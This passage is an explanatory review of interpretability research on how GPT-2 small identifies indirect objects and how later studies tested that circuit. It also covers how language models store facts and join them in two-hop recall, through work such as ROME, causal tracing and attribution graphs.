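If the model picks the right name because it appears only once, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team therefore put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause about the gift, so that Mary and John were each named twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23.

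When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the errors did not come simply from adding a sentence.

This was a successful prediction from the circuit, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without it. The result also shows that the algorithm is incomplete. Taken literally, it has no answer when both names appear twice, because it removes both, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three-quarters of cases. The team noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too, but their analysis didn't cover this.

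### Work under a streetlight

In the paper, Wang and colleagues say they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and has an algorithm that people can understand. When they announced the work, they called it "streetlight interpretability" because it examines only behaviours that are easy to see. They had picked a crisp, algorithmic task in large part because they expected to succeed with it. They said it was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general, and of the behaviours people might most want to understand.

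The team chose this task because one with discrete steps seemed more likely to have discrete parts, and to depend on one circuit rather than a mixture of many. They also wanted to study a real language model, to find out whether interpreting larger models was hopeless. Redwood Research was looking for more behaviours of this kind and asked the public to suggest ones that a simple heuristic could describe.

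Even within this task, the logit difference varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean, and the team had no good explanation for the variation. They thought the model probably used subtly different circuits for different templates, and that the one they had found was likely the most active across the whole set. They also suspected that most language model behaviours come from many heuristics spread across many parts of the model.

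The paper's abstract more optimistically presents the work as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. It is some evidence, because the team found a good deal that was intelligible in GPT-2 small, when they could have found nothing. But GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time, and the team had deliberately chosen an easy task.

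An explanation can also score a high percentage and still miss what matters most in a large model. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10 and a large model achieves 2.1. An explanation that achieves 2.6 accounts for 94% of the improvement, but a model a hundredth of the size might also reach 2.6. The explanation could then be missing everything the larger model does better.

Wang and colleagues also compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where discoveries in one species can be valuable beyond it. This is a better defence of a narrow example, because biologists also choose species such as fruit flies partly for convenience. Name-picking doesn't have to be a typical task for this defence to work, but researchers do have to check which discoveries carry over. The team began checking with the next larger model, GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly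 affected the output, but some of them attended to neither name, which suggested more complex behaviour.

### Praise, reviewers and a harder test

Other researchers welcomed the work. Nanda called it perhaps the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model in the walkthrough. He later credited the work with starting a line of research on narrow sets of sentences and used it as a standard example in his teaching.

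Reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, were more critical. The programme chairs passed on their concerns and asked for a stronger discussion of limitations and substantial changes to claims that were overstated or poorly supported. One problem was that the paper defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". A reviewer also questioned the use of an average, since a circuit's scores can be too high on some sentences and too low on others and still average close to the model's.

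Wang and colleagues made their claims more modest in the final abstract. An earlier version described 28 heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning". The final version gives 26 heads and doesn't mention logical reasoning.

The work also led colleagues at Redwood Research to develop a stricter test, described in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers state exactly which parts of a model carry which information, then swap everything that this hypothesis treats as interchangeable. If the hypothesis implies that an activation doesn't matter, they replace it with the activation from a randomly chosen input. If it implies that an activation represents only whether a name is repeated, the replacement can come from any input that matches the original in that respect. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's behaviour should stay the same after all these swaps.

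The method uses activations from real inputs because averages remove variation and can put a model into states it never normally reaches. Suppose a model uses a backup part only when the main part is off, and the main part's average output happens to be zero. Replacing the main part's output with that average would activate the backup, and the main part would look irrelevant. Replacing it with a random output from another sentence would leave the backup inactive, and the model's performance would drop.

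Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit and posted the results. In the first test, all MLPs could pass on information freely, but among attention heads, only those in the circuit could, and only in their proposed roles. The model kept 50% of its logit difference. In a second test, which preserved only the direct connections between heads in the circuit, it kept 22%.

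Both figures are well below 87%. Variengien said this was because random replacements do more damage than averages, and because the new test checked the proposed connections as well as the list of heads. The faithfulness test had checked only the list, so a name mover could, for example, read an induction head's output directly, although the proposed circuit has no such connection.

The results were also very noisy, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points across 100 examples. Variengien suspected that different names triggered different mechanisms, and was unsure how to interpret the percentages. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit was among the best small sets of connections for describing the behaviour, but that many connections outside it also mattered. Variengien thought the explanation was weaker than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not weak enough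 to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

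## Later tests of the indirect object circuit

Few results in mechanistic interpretability have had as many follow-ups as the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Later studies have repeatedly found that the attention heads Wang and colleagues identified play roughly the roles originally described. They have given less support to the claim that these heads form a single circuit that explains how the model does the task.

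### When both names appear twice

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats the second name, but they tested only the full model this way. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both the model and the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They inserted "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink, and a longer version added that Mary sat on a bench. In both versions, the three-step algorithm leaves no name to output.

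They averaged the scores over 200 sentences of each kind:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model's preference for "Mary" weakened with each extra mention, but the circuit did about as well with three mentions as with one. With three mentions, the circuit was much better at the task than the model it was supposed to explain.

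Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. In the full model, some heads detect a repeated name at both the second "John" and the second "Mary". Both signals reach the S-inhibition heads. One of these heads, 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), attends about equally to the two repeats, so it steers the name movers away from the right answer as well as the wrong one.

The published circuit includes the repeat-detecting heads only at the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original sentences. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including what those same heads do at the second "Mary". This has three consequences:

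1. The signal that "Mary" is a repeat disappears, while the signal about "John" remains.
2. Head 8.6 now attends mainly to the second "John".
3. The name movers avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

The ablation therefore reveals the answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject. It can't be detected on the original sentences, where "John" is the only repeated name.

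They repeated the path-patching search to find out how the full model handles the new sentences. The same heads mattered, and no others had a large enough effect to add. The new circuits keep all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original, and add 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. These additions make the circuits worse at the task but closer to the full model, with logit differences of 1.62 and 0.97, a little under 80% of the model's.

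Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is a fair claim about which heads take part, although some of the overlap was guaranteed because they made the new circuits by adding to the old one. The conclusion doesn't hold for the circuit as published, which was a badly misleading account of the model on sentences only three words longer.

They only partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Two of the four S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right. The order of the names also matters. The model's logit difference averaged about 2.8 when the right name came first and 1.2 when it came second. This difference may begin in one of the previous-token heads, which attends mainly to whichever name came first.

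### Sentences the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on the original kind of sentence. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm reports running the model on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that fit the half of the original templates in which the repeated name comes first. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about 125,000 of them (1.35%).

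Some names produced more errors than others. When Lisa was giving something to Katie, the logit difference averaged 0.02, so the model had almost no preference between the two names. It also did badly when Lisa was giving something to Alicia, Michelle or Samantha. The next two larger GPT-2 models had far lower error rates, 0.04% and 0.06%, and their errors showed no obvious pattern. The three-step algorithm treats all names alike, so it can't explain why the model did badly when Lisa was the giver.

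Errors this rare hardly affect an average, so a circuit can score well without reproducing any of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how many of them circuits reproduce. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences and found 884 in which it preferred the wrong name. They then ran four circuits on those 884 sentences and on 10,000 that the model got right, and counted how often each circuit preferred the same name as the model.

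One of the four was the original circuit of 26 heads. The other three came from automated methods that search for a small set of connections. All three searches were optimised to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so their objective did not favour right answers over the model's own answers.

With mean ablation, the circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit matched 15.2% of the model's errors and chose the right name in the other cases, even though its average logit difference was 96% faithful by Zhang and colleagues' version of the measure. Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the errors.

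The circuits might reproduce the model's errors poorly because most of those errors are near-ties, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the errors with right answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins, and the circuits still matched the right answers more often. Giving errors half of the total weight in one of the automated searches raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

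They had more success with restoring heads that the original circuit leaves out. They searched every head in the model at 25 kinds of position in the sentence and selected 63 combinations of head and position to restore. On 26,000 new sentences, the model made 225 errors, and the enlarged circuit matched 75.1% of them, up from 14.2%. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind matched at most 41.3% of the errors. When they instead raised the score of the repeated name until the circuit lost as many right answers, it matched 20.4%.

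The restored heads also suggest why the model fails. Many of them carry information about the object that changes hands. For the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of these, it did so only when the S-inhibition heads were free to respond, so much of the effect passes through heads in the original circuit.

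Whether John gives Mary a bone or a snack can therefore affect which name GPT-2 small predicts, although the three-step algorithm does not use the object. The 63 additions are a lot for a circuit that began with 26 heads, and they still leave a quarter of the errors unexplained.

### One circuit or one for each kind of sentence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model used slightly different circuits for different templates. Three studies from 2026 support this.

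Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every sentence. Their method starts with a head that matters and looks for a small set of signals, coming from earlier parts of the model, that would stop the head attending where it does if they were removed. It then repeats the search for the parts that sent those signals. The method doesn't need patching or a second set of sentences.

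In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups depended on the wording instead.

Both groups in GPT-2 small use the same name mover, head 9.9, but it receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an AI-written label describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 adds a matching signal at "to", which draws the name mover to "Kelly". This can't work when the right name comes first, so in those sentences the name mover relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. These results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position rather than a name, but suggest that there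 is more than one way to encode the position. Franco and colleagues warn that the labels are suggestive rather than conclusive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed their test.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a different method on three tasks, including this one, and again found that circuits depended on the template. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers the endless ways people can phrase a task, and that someone who adjusts a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't be sure what will happen with a new phrasing.

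But two circuits can share few connections and still do the same job, so a more direct test is to run the circuit found for one kind of sentence on another kind. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with seven variants of the task. Some had three people instead of two, some changed the syntax and some used single letters instead of names. They compared seven pairs of variants in each of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

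Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 3 of the 21 comparisons, none of them in GPT-2 small. In 14, one circuit worked on both variants but the other did not, which could mean that the first contains the mechanism of the second plus something extra. In the remaining 4, neither circuit worked on the other variant.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score well on a mixture of templates even when the model uses different mechanisms for them. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, this circuit was 92% faithful on addition and 70% on the boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone failed completely on the boxes, and a circuit found on the boxes alone was only 12% faithful on addition. Nearly all the connections in the combined circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits.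 The search had merged two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this. The original name circuit was found on 15 pooled templates, so its score doesn't rule out a similar mixture.

### Different circuits for the same sentences

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores also depend on the details of the ablation, and Zhang and colleagues' results include a clear example in which the sentences stayed the same. The original circuit was 96% faithful when they replaced the outputs of the heads outside it with averages, 64% when they used outputs from individual sentences that contain three different names, and 91% when they used constants trained to disturb the model as little as possible.

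In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that differed from one another. They ran an automated search on GPT-2 small, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits gave the right name the higher score every time, even with everything else in the model set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

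For example, suppose that 40 connections each add 0.1 to the right name's lead. Any ten of them give it a lead of 1, so every set of ten passes if the test measures only which name is ahead. Chen and colleagues prove a similar, more general result under simplifying assumptions about how contributions add up.

They also found a circuit with just three connections that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and then head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit leaves out the connections that normally determine where the head attends, so the head presumably attends equally to every position. "John" appears twice, so its score would fall about twice as much as Mary's. If so, the circuit does little more than count names, and it would fail if Mary were mentioned as often as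 John.

The variety among these circuits seems to come partly from a lenient test. The full model got all of Chen and colleagues' test sentences right, so a circuit had no errors to reproduce. When they used another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections if circuits only had to give the right name, and 34% if they had to match the model's probabilities for all next tokens. Stricter requirements rule out more circuits but still leave more than one.

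Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid account among many, and that GPT-2 small has no single privileged mechanism for the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, agree that searches return many different circuits but doubt that the differences mean much. They studied a simple copying task rather than the name task, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words were.

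Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word inputs did not disrupt the copying. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms there. The researchers conclude that the search picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits.

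The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because their methods differed. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ and judged them only by whether they gave the right answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an ordinary search and tested what the circuits had in common. On the name task, results from Franco and colleagues and from Rai and colleagues point to some real differences in mechanism between kinds of sentence. But for any one kind of sentence, a difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that the model computes the answer in two ways.

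Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when a test kept every connection leaving the chosen parts than when it kept only the chosen connections. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test kept every such connection, which may partly explain why the name circuit did so much worse in Variengien's retest.

### Are the backup heads really backups?

Wang and colleagues described the backup name movers as attention heads that take over when the ordinary name movers are ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation does not switch these backup heads on.

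Instead of deleting a part, they turned its signal down gradually and measured how much a later part contributed at each setting. A setting of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They found that the later part's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × setting

A head with a constant of 0.5 and a slope of −0.4 contributes 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in normal operation, so it looks unimportant. Removing the earlier signal raises its contribution to 0.5, because that signal had been reducing it all along. A researcher who only compares the model before and after an ablation would mistakenly think that an inactive head had become active.

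Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from a different task, judging statements true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In that task, 68 of the 81 later parts they examined had a reliable slope. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven had negative slopes. They therefore read the backup effect as the release of a connection that was already active.

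This account would make dropout unnecessary as an explanation. But it doesn't explain why training produces heads that work against each other, and three of the ten heads did not fit it.

### Other tasks

A 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides the best evidence that the heads in the circuit aren't specialised for sentences about Mary and John. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 medium shares about 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects.

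This supports the hope that a model contains a limited set of reusable parts, so that work on one task helps with the next. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study compared whole heads rather than connections, extracted only one circuit for each task and did not systematically run each circuit on the other task. A head can receive quite different signals in two versions of the same task, as head 9.9 does, so finding a head in two circuits doesn't establish that it does the same thing in both.

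*The Same But Different* found that models also use many of the same parts when the name task is translated into another language. Franco and colleagues confirmed this in mGPT, a multilingual model, with English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but found that some of the signals between those parts were specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages tended to be more alike, although this comparison covers only six pairs of languages.

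### Other models

A 2024 study by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the name circuit through the training of Pythia models and across sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, it found that the algorithm stayed stable while the heads that carried it out changed. This is the most encouraging result on generalising across models, and it resembles the findings on induction heads, whose function recurs more reliably than their details. However, all the models belonged to one family and were trained on the same kind of data. Franco and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M suggests that differences between families may be larger.

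The Mamba architecture, which processes text without attention heads, is a harder test. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes a partial circuit with a bottleneck at layer 39, which stores the names in a linear form. Tools developed for transformers worked after some adaptation, but the circuit did not carry over, because the original name movers are attention heads.

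Transformers can identify indirect objects with a simpler circuit than GPT-2 small's. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input had two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker where the answer should go. A single layer with two attention heads and no MLPs solved it perfectly.

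The two heads divide the work in a simple way. One mainly raises the scores of both names, while the other mainly raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. In an idealised version, with each head changing a score by 1:

score of the right name = 1 + 1 = 2
score of the wrong name = 1 − 1 = 0

A model with only one head gave each name a probability of about one half.

Adhikari suggests that the circuit in GPT-2 small may be more complex because the model has to do many other things. That is plausible, but the symbolic task is also much easier. It has only six names, the repeated name is always in the same place, and training covered all 60 possible inputs. GPT-2 small first has to find the names in sentences that vary in length and wording. The tiny model still shows that the task alone doesn't determine the mechanism, as the different algorithms for modular addition also suggest.

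### What survives of the 2022 account

The list of heads has held up best. Nainani and colleagues recovered the main groups when they searched again with new sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the errors they could reproduce pass through the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so these heads contribute to the model's failures as well as its successes. The rough order in which the groups of heads act has also held up.

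The three-step algorithm is accurate only as a summary of what usually happens on sentences like the original ones. GPT-2 small's prediction also depends on the order of the names, which names they are and what John is giving away, none of which the algorithm includes.

The faithfulness score of 87% is now only weak evidence that the explanation is nearly complete. The score depends on replacing the other heads' outputs with averages, and a circuit can get a similar score while reproducing few of the model's errors. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that the circuit was incomplete but couldn't tell what was missing. Zhang and colleagues have since identified some of what was missing.

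The 2022 list is still a good starting point for deciding which heads to examine when GPT-2 small picks a name, but it is much less useful for predicting when the model will pick the wrong one.

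## Two-hop recall: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

The sentence about Mary and John already contains the answer, so GPT-2 small only has to select it. But a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas includes neither "Texas" nor "Austin", so a model has to retrieve both from its weights, unless it has learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question followed several years of work on the simpler problem of where a model stores a single fact.

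### Where a model keeps a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle", the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model loses information about the subject.
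3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

effect = probability of "Seattle" with the activation restored − probability of "Seattle" in the noisy run

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

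They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the position where the model outputs its answer.

To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject's name produces, and the value is the vector that the MLP adds in response. ROME first searches for a value that makes the model give the desired new answer. It then changes the matrix so that

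new matrix × key for "Eiffel Tower" = value that leads to "Rome"

while disturbing the responses to other keys as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues used this method to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model not only repeated the new sentence but also placed the tower in Rome when the prompt was about travelling to the tower from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked what was nearby.

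They also tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. An edit should work on other wordings of the same fact, but it shouldn't move other landmarks to Rome:

| Method | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, other wordings | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
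| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns, but its edits worked in just one direction. GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

The post *But is it really in Rome?* ranks the ROME paper among the most influential in the AI alignment community, but reports that many people were surprised to hear of ROME's limitations.

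### Editing works where tracing doesn't point

On average, tracing pointed to the middle layers, and edits generalised best there, so the two methods seemed to support each other. But if tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, it should also predict which layer is best for editing that fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. Yet ROME's average score for installing a new answer was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

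The correlation between tracing effects and edit success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6 it was −0.13, meaning that edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there. Across all layers, which layer was edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to predict but also makes it hard to use edits to confirm where a fact is.

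Hase and colleagues also made the editing task more like tracing by requiring an edit to produce the right answer from a noisy subject. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

The two studies are compatible. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer while the model runs. An edit only has to add different information before later layers use it, which is probably possible at many layers. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, editing one layer to change where the model places the Eiffel Tower shows that the layer can store the fact, but not that the fact was originally stored there.

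### The attribution graph for Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the Dallas question to introduce attribution graphs. The researchers trained a second network to stand in for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network uses a small number of its 30 million features at a time, and many of the features have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, the graph shows which features are active and how strongly each directly affects the others and the answer. The researchers then removed the parts that matter little and grouped similar features by hand.

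The stand-in does not reproduce the model perfectly, so the graph makes up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why an attention head moved it there.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph contains these steps:

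Dallas → Texas
capital → say a capital
Texas + say a capital → say Austin

The researchers label features "say Austin" if they raise the score of "Austin" as the next word. They also noticed a feature in a late layer that lowers that score when "Austin" is the likely next word, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed each group of features by setting the features to negative multiples of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

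The best-known test replaced the middle step. The researchers found a set of "California" features using a second prompt that asked about Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

Some of the other checks were easier to pass than they look. The method fixed the activations in earlier layers, so certain effects on features in those layers were bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to Sacramento.

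That switch is good evidence that the model represents the state internally and that later parts of the model use that representation. It doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on that representation. The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues say that real two-step reasoning coexists with this shortcut. A strong enough intervention towards California could change the answer even if the shortcut normally contributed much of the support for "Austin".

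*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes its published examples, which include planning rhymes and adding 36 and 59, as a biased sample. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. That figure is their rough judgement of how often the method worked. It doesn't measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku joins two facts through a middle step, which would require a large sample of questions.

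### Thousands of questions instead of one

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had built such a sample a year before the Dallas example, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). It contained 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle entity is Stevie Wonder. They used it to test three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

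They tested each hop separately. For the hop from the song to the singer, they measured how strongly the model's activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" favoured the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked whether this score was higher than when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

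For the hop from the singer to his mother, they adjusted the activations slightly to strengthen the model's recall of "Stevie Wonder". If the model uses that information, its predictions should move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again at the best layer, so the larger model was no better at this second hop, although it was better at identifying the singer.

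Both tests succeeded together in roughly 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues thought this might be an underestimate, because they looked at one layer and one route at a time, and a model may have several. But the tests were also easy to pass, since they required only that a score move in the right direction, not that the model give the right answer.

The average hid large differences between types of question. In the largest model, up to 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence of both hops, while other types showed almost none. The evidence was most consistent across model sizes for questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its leader.

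A model can also answer correctly through a shortcut if the first and last entities often appear together in its training text. Some of the same researchers later built a stricter test that excluded questions where this was likely. On that test, the best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the middle entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

### Finding the middle fact too late

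Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed an explanation, based on the order of the layers, for why a model can know two facts but fail to join them. They wrote 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question that the model still answered correctly when part of the prompt was missing, in this case either the song or the word "performer".

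They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts. They did this in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 172 to 656 questions in each group.

They used Patchscopes to find out what an activation represented. This method inserts the activation into a different prompt, which contains several names with short descriptions, and lets the model continue the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, the activation presumably contained information about him.

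This worked for the middle entity in 46–75% of the correctly answered questions, usually with activations from the early layers at the end of the song's title. The final answer typically appeared later, at the end of the prompt. This order is consistent with the model identifying Lennon, passing this information along and then looking up his spouse.

The lookup could fail because each layer has its own weights. If only early layers can supply Lennon's spouse, and the model identifies Lennon after those layers, it can't use them. On average, the middle entity appeared in later layers for the failed questions, but only in four of the six models.

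To test the idea more directly, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" lets the earlier layers process information that first became available only after they had run. In up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

That percentage overstates how useful the method is in practice, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as a success if any pair worked. But it does show that many failures were not due to missing knowledge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between knowing facts and combining them, and notes that models often retrieve the middle entity without using it in higher layers.

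### Why Dallas is a favourable case

Models have even more trouble combining facts they have only just learned. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. No earlier text could have linked these facts, so the models had to combine them to answer correctly.

The models did well on two-hop questions when they could write out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn that an invented person lives in a real city, then use its existing knowledge to name the country.

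These results suggest that being able to recall each fact separately isn't enough for two-hop recall. It may help if the middle entity appears in many other facts in the training text, both as an answer and as a subject. Texas is an extreme case, because training text must contain a great many statements that places are in Texas and many others about Texas itself. A fictional person who appears in only two invented facts has no such background.

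The Dallas question also has a convenient middle entity, Texas. Studies that tested many questions found the best results when the middle entity was a country, and a US state is similar in having a short, common name and a fixed set of well-known properties, including one capital. Texas probably also suits the researchers' tools, because a network that represents a model with a limited number of features is more likely to have a feature for Texas than for an obscure singer.

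Well-known geography also makes shortcuts more likely. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so a correct answer alone is little evidence of how the model reached it. The swap to California was therefore necessary, and it established that a two-hop mechanism exists in a model that people used. But the larger studies show that we should not expect the same success with questions about singers' mothers or birth years.

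### Two and three hops in newer models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that models have since become much better at two-hop recall. The test did not allow chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

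Greenblatt chose questions that linked unrelated facts, to make memorised answers unlikely. Each type of question had many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. Newer models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4 outscored the newer Opus 4.5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may score higher.

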